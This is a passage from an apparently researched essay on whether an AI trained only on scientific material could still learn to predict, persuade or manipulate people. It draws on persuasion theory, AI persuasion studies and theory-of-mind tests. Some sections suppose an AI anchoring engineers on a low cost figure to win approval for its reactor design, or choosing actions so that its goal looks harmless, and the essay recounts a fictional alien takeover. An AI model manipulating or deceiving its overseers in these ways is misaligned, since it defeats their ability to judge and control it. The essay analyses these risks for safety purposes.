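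If a capable system needs so little human data, a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of the human material from an AI's training data might not be enough to keep it ignorant of people. But Cornelisse and colleagues built their training around the 30 minutes of human driving, and rewarded the program for following that data in every situation it met. A science-only AI's training would not give such emphasis to a few stray documents about people. Driving conventions are also simpler than those of a family or a trade union, and vary little between drivers.

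Even the program that used no human driving was trained with some information about people, because its road maps, starting positions and destinations all came from Waymo's recordings of real traffic.

The largest weakness is that the human drivers in the tests were recordings. They followed their original paths whatever the program did, and sometimes ran into it from behind, so the researchers counted at-fault collisions separately. In the 200 most difficult scenes, programs that had used human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of tests. The programs learned to fit in with what drivers had already done, and nobody yet knows how well they would cope with drivers who respond to them.

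## From predicting people to influencing them

A program that drives or cooks alongside people mostly has to fit in with what they already do. One way to change what people do is to change their incentives, as the airline manager could by raising the bonus. Another is to give them information, and economists have worked out how much a speaker can influence a listener who reasons perfectly this way.

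### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

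If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he investigates so thoroughly that the truth always comes out, she convicts 30 per cent. He does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The probability of guilt after an incriminating report is then 0.5, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

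| Investigation | Judge convicts | Judge decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals everything | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best choice | 60% | 70% |

The last column shows that the judge is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

No investigation can do better than 60 per cent. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and someone who follows it can't expect evidence to push her belief in a particular direction. The beliefs she might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the belief she started with:

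Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀

Here μ₀ is her initial belief that the defendant is guilty and τ(μ) is the probability that she ends up with belief μ. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Suppose she convicts with probability c. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so her average belief is at least 0.5c. That average has to be 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6. A judge who required a belief of 0.9 would convict at most a third of defendants.

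Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit, so for any set of beliefs that averages to the starting belief, some investigation would produce it. The prosecutor can exploit this because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her belief in the defendant's guilt reaches 0.5. If she instead set a fine in proportion to that belief, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated.

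### What the prosecutor needs to know

The result assumes a good deal about the judge:

- She starts with the same probability of guilt as the prosecutor.
- She knows how the investigation works, including how often it incriminates innocent people.
- She applies Bayes' rule without mistakes.
- She convicts if she is exactly undecided.
- She hears nothing from anyone else.

In a survey of this research, Kamenica (2019) also describes listeners who understand where their information comes from and respond to it rationally. The prosecutor has to know the judge's starting belief and how sure she must be to convict.

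He also has to be unable to lie about the result or hide it. Similar constraints exist in practice. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the American Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers who want to publish in a leading journal must register their trials before they recruit anyone. If the prosecutor could report whatever he liked, the judge would have no reason to listen. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker bound in this way gains at least as much as he could under any other rules of communication. So he can't persuade this judge more than 60 per cent of the time by talking to her. To do better, he would have to exploit some mistake of hers, and formal agent theory doesn't tell him which mistakes people make.

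The prosecutor's best plan can fail if he is slightly wrong about the judge's starting belief. Suppose he thinks she believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, but she believes that only 25 per cent are. After an incriminating report, she puts the probability of guilt at about 0.44 and acquits, so he never gets a conviction. He could protect himself with an investigation that incriminates one in three innocent people instead of three in seven. An incriminating report would then lead her to convict whether her starting belief was 0.25 or 0.3. If 30 per cent of defendants really are guilty, she would convict 53 per cent of all defendants, which is about seven fewer convictions per hundred than the original plan gets when he is right about her belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a related problem, in which the judge knows from experience how many defendants are guilty but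 the prosecutor is new and doesn't.

Disagreement can also help a speaker. In Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, a politician tries to get more effort out of a bureaucrat by publicising the results of a policy experiment. An experiment can make the bureaucrat work harder on average only if the two start with different beliefs. Similarly, the judge expects her belief to average 0.3 after an investigation, but a prosecutor who is sure that half of all defendants are guilty expects a thorough investigation to raise it to 0.5 on average. To use this difference, he has to know where her beliefs differ from his, and he can't deduce that.

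### Students as prosecutors and judges

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019; revised version published in *Econometrica*, 2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego turned the example into a laboratory game with 384 students at New York University. The computer draws a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. A receiver, who plays the judge, guesses the colour and earns $2 for being right. A sender, who plays the prosecutor, earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red.

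Before the draw, the sender publicly chooses a rule for what message to send for each colour. The best rule in theory is to say "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. The message "red" is then true half the time, which is just often enough for the receiver to believe it, so the receiver guesses red in two-thirds of rounds.

The researchers varied the chance that the sender would have to stick to the announced rule, rather than being able to change it secretly after seeing the ball. They also varied whether the sender could lie or only keep quiet. They measured how much information senders gave by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect user of Bayes' rule would make. This correlation is 0 if the messages reveal nothing useful and 1 if they reveal everything.

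| Chance of having to keep to the rule | Sender can lie: predicted | Sender can lie: observed | Sender can only keep quiet: predicted | Sender can only keep quiet: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The theory correctly predicted that, as senders became more tightly bound to their rules, those who could lie would give more information and those who could only keep quiet would give less. Both changes would be hard to guess without the mathematics. But the theory got the sizes of the effects wrong. It predicted that a ban on lying would make no difference when senders had to keep to their rules, and the ban more than doubled the measure of information.

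Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behave as if they had no way to bind themselves. When senders could lie and had an 80 per cent chance of being held to the rule, about 30 per cent of strategies amounted to saying "red" whatever the ball's colour. A sensible receiver ignores that message and guesses blue, so the sender earns nothing. Another 46 per cent of strategies were close to the theoretical best. These figures come from the last ten of 25 rounds, when the students had already practised a lot. A sender who had read Kamenica and Gentzkow would have avoided the mistake from the start.

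Receivers didn't follow Bayes' rule either. Most guessed red once the evidence passed a personal threshold, which varied from one receiver to another. Against these receivers, a sender who always had to keep to their own rule would have earned most by giving somewhat more information than in theory, with a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. This means calling a blue ball red about 37 per cent of the time instead of half. Because the thresholds varied, a small miscalculation hurt the sender much less than it hurts the prosecutor with a slightly more trusting judge.

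In this case, theory translated into influence fairly well, though much of the social knowledge it lacked came from the rules of the game, as in Avalon.

### Programs that steer choices

Psychologists have also tried to steer people by controlling the rewards that follow their choices. In one task, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares on a screen and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. A designer secretly tries to make the person favour one square, the target. Before each choice, the designer decides which squares will carry a reward, but each square must carry exactly 25 rewards over the whole task. The designer therefore cannot simply reward the person for choosing the target, and someone who sampled both squares evenly would find them equally rewarding.

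To do well, a designer needs to know how people learn from rewards. A simple formal model called Q-learning assumes that a person keeps an estimate of each option's value and corrects it after trying the option:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

If someone has an estimate of 0 and then receives a reward of 1, their estimate rises to 0.1 if α is 0.1 and to 0.5 if α is 0.5. A person with a higher α is won over and put off more quickly. A reasoner who had never met anyone could write down this equation, since it describes a sensible way to learn, and computer scientists use it to train machines. But the reasoner would have to observe people to find the value of α for them, or to get any evidence that they learn this way at all.

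Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used data instead of an equation. They trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had done the task with ordinary reward schedules, then trained a second program, by trial and error, to steer the network's choices. The second program then set the rewards for 157 new people while tracking each person's choices. These people chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. Against the neural network, the program had achieved 76 per cent.

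The program learned to steer people by experimenting only on a model of them. The model was built from the choices of people nobody was steering, yet what the program learned also worked on new people. Dezfouli and colleagues also report success in a task that required people to hold back a response and in a money-exchange game. In the game, they trained one version of the program to increase its own earnings and another to produce a fair outcome, so the same method can serve either purpose.

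They also ran a test that replaced the human data with choices by 1,000 simulated Q-learners, without giving the program the equation that produced those choices. The program got the simulated learners to choose the target 73 per cent of the time, about as often as earlier researchers had using the equation. So with enough observations, the program did almost as well without the theory. A science-only AI would be in the reverse position, with the theory but no observations, and would have to rely on people resembling Q-learners.

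Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced this task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They proposed a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice influence people more effectively than the qualitative principles psychologists usually rely on. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes how teams of academics used one or the other to design reward schedules. The mathematical models did better than psychological intuition, according to *Beyond intuition*, a Hebrew University news release.

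Even a mathematical model like this depends on knowledge of people, because its numbers, like α in Q-learning, have to come from observing them. Both sides in the competition knew about people, but the winning side had written its knowledge down in a form that allowed calculation. A psychologist may be sure that early rewards make a strong impression, yet have no way to work out how many of the 25 to use early.

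### Predicting which messages will persuade

Influencing people usually involves talking to them, and the things one could say are too varied to list with a payoff for each. Experience should therefore matter more, and political campaigns do pay for it.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 written messages from political practitioners and compared how well practitioners and ordinary people could tell which ones were persuasive. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Despite having spent years trying to persuade voters, the practitioners did about as poorly as Green's game theorists, who forecast disputes hardly better than students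 did.

One likely reason is that practitioners rarely find out whether they were right. Suppose one message would win over 51 per cent of people and another 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference in a simple experiment, a campaign would need to show each message to about 39,000 people. Nobody picks up a difference that small from doorstep conversations or from winning an election. If most messages from competent professionals work about equally well, even an excellent judge of people will struggle to rank them, which may be part of the reason that forecasters of messages look bad.

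Campaigns have responded by testing their advertisements. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. That averages about 800 people per advertisement, enough to find an unusually good or bad one but too few to tell similarly effective ones apart with a simple yes-or-no question.

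These results narrow the gap between an experienced persuader and a newcomer, but only in choosing among finished messages. All 172 messages were written by people who knew what voters worry about and which words would sound strange or insulting. A newcomer with no social knowledge would probably fail at writing such messages.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 people. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Adapting arguments to the individual listener and using a larger model each had a smaller effect. A check of 466,769 of the models' claims found that the methods that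 made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

That study didn't compare the models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In three of them, a listener rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

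| Persuaders | Number | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

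In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners their views again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. They found no lasting effect on donations either. The listeners were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a friend or family doctor might well do better than the canvassers did.

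Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge allows for the fact that the prosecutor chose the evidence, so nobody can count on moving her belief in a particular direction, and she keeps a new belief until she has a reason to change it. These listeners instead moved predictably towards whatever the persuader was arguing for, then mostly moved back. The comparison is loose, because agreement with a policy isn't quite a probability and the debaters had chosen positions that were easy to argue for. Still, someone who planned a campaign expecting people to behave like the judge would have underestimated how far a conversation moves them and overestimated how long the change lasts.

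### Why the AI was more persuasive

The evidence suggests that the AI beat professional canvassers because it supplied far more information, not because it was unusually perceptive about people.

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent, and listeners had almost no ability to tell when a persuader was making things up.

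Social skill seemed to matter less. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on stories, the listener's values, or asking questions and listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, did no better than the amateurs who had won places through the tournament.

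The explanation is uncertain because the slowed-down AI differed from the normal one in length and delay as well as in claims. It's also unclear whether each claim adds a little, a longer list is more likely to include a claim that appeals to the listener, or a long list simply looks like a strong case. The result also comes from typed conversations about policy, and may not apply to something like calming an angry nurse, where listing 37 facts might make things worse.

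Like the newest game-playing systems, these chatbots aren't evidence of what formal agent theory can achieve by itself, because they learned from human writing, which includes many arguments and much advice on how to win them. The researchers also told them to focus on giving information because earlier experiments on people had found that this worked best. Even when slowed down to remove its speed advantage, the AI was as persuasive as coached debaters, and it must have got much of that ability from human text. A science-only AI would have had neither the human text nor the results of those experiments.

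If persuasion depends largely on supplying many relevant claims quickly, rather than on reading each listener closely, a science-only AI may be persuasive on scientific questions even if it knows nothing about people. It would presumably argue poorly about immigration or pensions, but it might argue well for its own reactor design to engineers who can't check every claim in the time they have. Engineers know more about reactors than most listeners know about policy, but knowledge gave only limited protection in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

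## Working out human behaviour from reasoning and indirect evidence

An AI trying to persuade engineers to approve its reactor design would do better if it knew something about them. Even if its developers had removed every text about people from its training data, it could try to deduce how a limited mind is likely to think. It could also look for clues in the technical material left in its training data, or learn from the engineers' replies.

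### Deriving biases from the cost of thinking

Economists arrived at the level-k model, with its few steps of reasoning, after watching people play games. Resource-rational analysis tries to derive limits like these instead. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, assume that a mind has limited time and computing power and makes the best use of both. In simplified form, it uses the procedure

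h* = argmax_{h ∈ H} { E[u(h)] − E[cost(h)] }

Here H is the set of mental procedures the mind can run, u(h) is the value of the decision that h leads to, and cost(h) is the value of the time and effort h takes. E stands for an average. A procedure that makes predictable mistakes can still be the best one if a more accurate one would take too long.

Anchoring, for example, is the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to its starting point, as with the poacher who leaned towards an even split. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues later explained anchoring as a sensible way to save time. In their account, people start from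 a number already in mind and adjust it step by step, and each step improves the estimate less than the one before.

Suppose a nurse wants to estimate what share of her colleagues would vote to strike. Given unlimited time, she would estimate 72 per cent from what she knows. She starts from a figure somebody has just mentioned, and each step of thought halves the remaining distance to 72. She considers a step worth the effort only if it reduces her error by more than 3 percentage points. If she starts from 40, the first three steps reduce her error by 16, 8 and 4 points. A fourth would reduce it by only 2, so she stops at 68. If she starts from 88, she stops at 76.

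| Cost of each step | Answer if she starts from 40 | Answer if she starts from 88 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| 3 | 68 | 76 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 80 | 16 |

The model implies that people will be more biased when the penalty for taking time is high and less biased when the penalty for mistakes is high. Lieder and his colleagues found both effects in experiments. A reasoner who had never met a person could have predicted them, because any mind whose thinking uses up limited resources should behave this way.

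To predict the nurse's answer, the reasoner would also need to measure where she starts, how much each step achieves, and how she values time and accuracy. H, the set of procedures, is probably the hardest thing to deduce. The formula doesn't imply that people will start from a number on a wheel, and a different set of procedures would produce biases that people don't have. Psychologists had known about anchoring for decades when they derived it, so they could tell which assumptions gave the right answer.

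But a manipulator may not need to know the exact size of a bias. An AI that wanted engineers to underestimate a reactor's cost could mention a low figure early and leave them little time to think. The AI could get the idea of time pressure from the formula alone, but it would have to guess that a figure mentioned in passing has any effect.

### Reading goals from actions

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning runs this backwards, from what someone did to what they probably wanted. It uses Bayes' rule:

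P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

Suppose a guard in the department store watches the husband on a camera and wants to know whether he is heading for the coffee bar or the toy department. At each junction, a visitor takes the route towards his goal 80 per cent of the time. If the guard considers the two goals equally likely, one turn towards the coffee bar raises the probability that the husband is going there to 80 per cent, and a second turn raises it to 94 per cent. If the guard knows that only one visitor in ten wants coffee, the same two turns raise it to 31 and then 64 per cent. He can use mathematics to update his belief, but he has to watch visitors to learn what they usually want.

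In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people reason this way. Participants watched a figure move through a simple maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three places. The best version of the model allowed the figure to change its goal on the way, and its answers correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.9.

This result is about what people think an agent wants, not what a real person wants. That may make it more useful for deception. A system that can calculate which goal an onlooker will infer from each action can use one more round of the same calculation to choose actions that make its own goal look harmless.

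Every such model also includes facts about its setting. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, 2026) point out that a model of someone in a maze includes the fact that people can't walk through walls, and a model of a tic-tac-toe player includes the rules. They propose separating theory of mind from this knowledge. Their candidate for the theory of mind part is a small programming language called memo, built around words like "knows", "wants" and "chooses". A researcher combines these words to describe a situation, such as a student choosing between food trucks, and adds the outside facts it requires.

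If Chandra and colleagues are right, the common core of all social reasoning is compact enough to write down, and a system that can do original mathematics might well reinvent it. But the language has several possible versions, including one they describe for a three-year-old who can't yet represent false beliefs. A system that invented the full version would have to observe people to learn which version each person uses, and it would still lack knowledge of the particular things people reason about, such as food trucks.

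### Separating goals from mistakes

The guard assumed that visitors usually walk towards what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) examined what happens without such an assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. (Stuart Armstrong is not the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong.) They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her behaviour, π, is what she would do in every situation. Her reward function, R, is how much she values each result. Her planner, p, turns values into behaviour and includes all her mistakes. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if

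p(R) = π

Suppose a nurse always votes to strike. Three explanations fit every vote she will ever cast: she wants strikes and is good at getting what she wants, she hates strikes and always does the opposite of what she wants, or she wants nothing and simply votes this way.

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Let K be the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can run the planner and reproduce the behaviour. The pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself:

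K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

where c is a small constant. The three explanations of the nurse's votes are close to this minimum. Each consists of a description of what she does and a few more lines, such as "and she wants the opposite". The true explanation might be that she wants fair treatment, overestimates the union's chances and gets tired in long meetings. It has to specify her wants and her weaknesses separately, so it is likely to be longer. A preference for simplicity therefore won't pick out the truth, and can't even rule out the claim that she wants the reverse of everything she chooses.

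More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if we know everything she would do. People get round the problem by making assumptions about each other, for example that someone who swears after losing a game wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine would need such assumptions too, and that it can't get them from behaviour alone.

A manipulator who knows nothing about people mostly doesn't need to make this separation. To get the nurse to sign, he needs to know what she will do after each thing he might say, which is part of π and is the same under all three explanations. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a program that steered people towards a target square without working out what anybody wanted.

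The separation is more useful when a manipulator has seen only a few of a person's choices and has to predict her response to something new. If his theory of her goals is wrong, his predictions will be wrong too, but he will find out when she does something else. Someone who wants to help her has no such test, because her behaviour can't show whether he gave her what she wanted or only what she would accept. If this is right, not understanding people would hinder an AI that is trying to serve them more than one that is trying to manipulate them.

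### Better reasoners among people

If reasoning can replace social knowledge, people who reason well should be better at predicting others. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) gave students a standard test of abstract reasoning that involved completing visual patterns. The students then split into groups of three and played ten rounds of a guessing game like Nagel's. Those with higher test scores guessed closer to the equilibrium, reached it more often and earned more.

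Gill and Prowse also told the students whether their opponents had scored high or low. The more able students reasoned further ahead, on average, against more able opponents, while the less able played much the same against everyone. So the better reasoners earned more partly because they used what they knew about their opponents. The magazine readers who submitted numbers near 0 were probably able too, but they got only one guess and no feedback.

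A guessing game is close to mathematics, so it favors people with mathematical ability. *Social Psychological Skill and Its Correlates* (Gollwitzer and Bargh, 2018) tested more ordinary social knowledge. In six studies, participants predicted well-established findings from social psychology, such as whether people work harder alone or in a group. People with higher cognitive ability and people who enjoyed thinking about hard problems did better. Introverted and melancholy people also did better, which is more surprising because one might expect sociable people to have seen more of how others behave.

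Gollwitzer and Bargh found that skill at predicting what people do on average was distinct from skill at taking tests or at intuitive physics. It was associated with less self-deception, so part of the advantage may come from seeing people without wishful thinking, and an AI might share that advantage. But someone could predict average behaviour correctly and still misjudge a particular person.

Everyone in these studies had spent a lifetime among people. The better reasoners may have learned more from that experience. If so, reasoning ability would add little for a reasoner without such experience.

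### Reasoning models and theory of mind

AI researchers can come a little closer to separating reasoning from experience. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train these models largely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If skill at formal reasoning carries over to understanding people, reasoning models should do better on tests of theory of mind than models that answer directly. Two papers from early 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about whether they do.

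*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models on three sets of questions. The questions in HiToM are about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carl believes, in stories where some characters lie. Those in ToMATO are about characters in conversations, and those in ToMBench cover many kinds of mental state. For three families of models, the table gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning and then with it.

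| Test | DeepSeek | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69, then 55 | 56, then 48 | 59, then 68 |
| ToMATO | 78, then 75 | 71, then 65 | 73, then 71 |
| ToMBench | 76, then 80 | 67, then 73 | 75, then 78 |

Reasoning helped on ToMBench, hurt on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. Longer reasoning could also lower accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered 84 per cent of HiToM questions correctly at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69 per cent at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning doesn't fully transfer to reasoning about people.

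The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 may have got some HiToM questions wrong because its answers were cut off before it had finished. Most of its wrong answers were 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. Wherever a model's settings allowed it, the researchers capped answers at 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which is about the same length in English. A cutoff would also explain why a smaller model did much better, at 71 per cent, when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. But the reasoning models also improved a lot when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests that the models had been matching answers to the list instead of working through the story.

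In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by giving models tests that psychologists designed for people. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box, and the listener has to say where Sally will look. Almost every model answered such questions perfectly, with or without reasoning. On longer stories about who knew what, Anthropic's Claude scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 92 per cent without.

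The researchers also wrote 14 new questions with small twists, in case the models had memorised the published ones. Claude earned 10 points out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. Without reasoning, it said that a man who had filled a shoe box with toys would believe the box's "nike shoes" label, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they could already reach, rather than giving them new social abilities.

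Every model got one particular twist wrong. A man puts a flower on a chest and goes out, and while he is away a woman moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false belief task and answered that he would look on the chest. It missed that the flower was apparently in plain view, so he would see it.

The two papers can both be right. De Haan and colleagues used a small number of short stories, and most of the models scored close to full marks. Gong and colleagues found their clearest failures on deeply nested beliefs, which rarely come up in ordinary life. Stronger models have since replaced the ones both teams tested. A more basic limitation for this question is that developers had trained all these models on enormous amounts of human writing, including novels, arguments and psychology textbooks, before training them to reason.

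Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, studied the effect of mathematical training more directly. One model trained on just 817 mathematics problems with long, self-checking solutions improved by about a tenth on difficult science questions and on a test of logic. Five models with more conventional training in mathematics or science had mixed results on eight general tests. WinoGrande was the only test on which all five did worse than comparable models, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. It requires common sense to work out, for example, which of two people a sentence refers to. Zhou and colleagues did not test theory of mind, and their models had also read human text, but the result doesn't suggest that learning mathematics automatically brings social understanding.

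### What technical material gives away

A science-only AI would not read novels, but people would still have written everything it read. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call what it would learn about people this way an implicit human model. Their transit problem is hard even to state without describing the passengers. They also mention research by Rohin Shah and colleagues on how a machine can infer preferences from the state of the world. In one of Shah's examples, a robot enters a room and finds an intact vase where people walk. Since nobody has knocked it over, people must have walked around it, so they probably want it unbroken.

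Technical writing is full of indirect evidence about how people behave. A mathematics textbook puts the exercises in order of difficulty, which shows what people find hard, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice exam show which mistakes they make. The prompt "Are you sure you want to delete this file?" was evidently written for users who act first and regret it afterwards. Medical researchers give some patients a dummy pill and don't tell the doctors which patients received it, because what people expect affects what they report. Even in pure mathematics, researchers who study how to divide a cake call a division "envy-free" if nobody would prefer another person's slice. A careful reader might infer that people compare their share with others', and so better predict how nurses will react to news of the administrators' raise.

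Most of these clues are about how people think and the mistakes they make, with less about what people love or resent. Many also fit several explanations. The message about deleting files might mean that people are impulsive, or only that the button is too close to another one.

Developers have a more immediate problem, because computer scientists study people directly. The paper on memo, two of whose four authors belong to a computer science department, discusses what three-year-olds understand about other people's beliefs. De Haan and colleagues, from Leiden University's computer science institute, describe stories involving white lies, sarcasm and double bluffs, and explain what the characters meant. Game theorists publish their experiments alongside their theorems. A filter that accepts computer science and rejects psychology would let all this through, including the kind of measurement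 that a reasoner can't deduce.

Developers would therefore have to filter by content rather than by subject. A very strict filter would accept only material that another intelligent species, with different bodies and a different history, would have been just as likely to write. Number theory would pass, but most engineering would not, because engineers design things for human hands, budgets and laws. That would exclude much of what people would want the system for. A looser filter will let through some material that reveals how people behave, and the driving programs that needed only 30 minutes of human data suggest that even a little can matter if a system can use it.

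### The story of the alien message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, made an especially strong claim about how much a reasoner can infer from a little evidence. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity plays the part of the AI. The stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit per second, and the flickers encode a picture of 4,194,304 bits. Another picture arrives ten years later. Scientists work out the physics of the world in the pictures from the first few. Much later, they realise that some of the objects are tentacled creatures trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that the aliens are not very bright, persuade them to provide access to the alien internet, and take over. To the aliens, who think much more slowly than people, the takeover lasts three days.

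Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The only firm limit on inference is that each bit of evidence can at best halve the remaining possibilities. Twenty bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, so four million bits could in principle rule out vastly more.

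Another condition he mentions is that a bit must be correlated with a quantity to carry information about it. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a detailed reply by a computational physicist, builds on this point. Two apples in a video fall side by side without visibly attracting each other, so the video looks like evidence against Newton's law. Their attraction is far too weak for a webcam to detect, and a slight breeze would hide it. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. More frames of the apples would mostly repeat the first few. The post's own images of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made without using Newton's law or general relativity. The physicist concludes that observations have to be fit for purpose.

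The same argument applies to people. A million hours of video of nurses walking down corridors would show how they move, but might contain nothing about how they react to an unfair offer. A single refusal in an ultimatum game would be more useful. But the physicist admits that no real AI would have to work with only two or three frames. A science-only AI might have read millions of documents, some of which would contain refusals.

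Yudkowsky's claim is also more plausible for physics than for people. He says the laws of physics are not very complicated, so a good reasoner could list them among its hypotheses before seeing anything. No short law implies that people asked to name a flower will say "rose". Their answer depends on evolution, history and a good deal of accident, and a reasoner would need evidence about each. Even in the story, evolutionary psychologists, who already know one intelligent species well, plan how to persuade the aliens. They also complete their study of the aliens' psychology by talking to the aliens.

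In a contest inspired by such stories, people tried to decode an unfamiliar message. The organiser published a file of numbers generated by a simple mathematical rule and gave participants two weeks to find the rule. They found it in two days, according to *alien message contest solution*. The organiser counts this in favour of intelligence, but concedes that the puzzle was too easy, partly because the file stored its numbers in a format that most programmers know.

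In 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that the artist Daniela de Paulis and her colleagues had designed to imitate an alien signal. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in only ten days, but a year passed before a father and daughter found that it depicted five amino acids. It took this long even though the senders and solvers were the same species and had learned the same chemistry. Someone who solved it would also have learned very little about what the senders wanted.

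### Learning from the people it deals with

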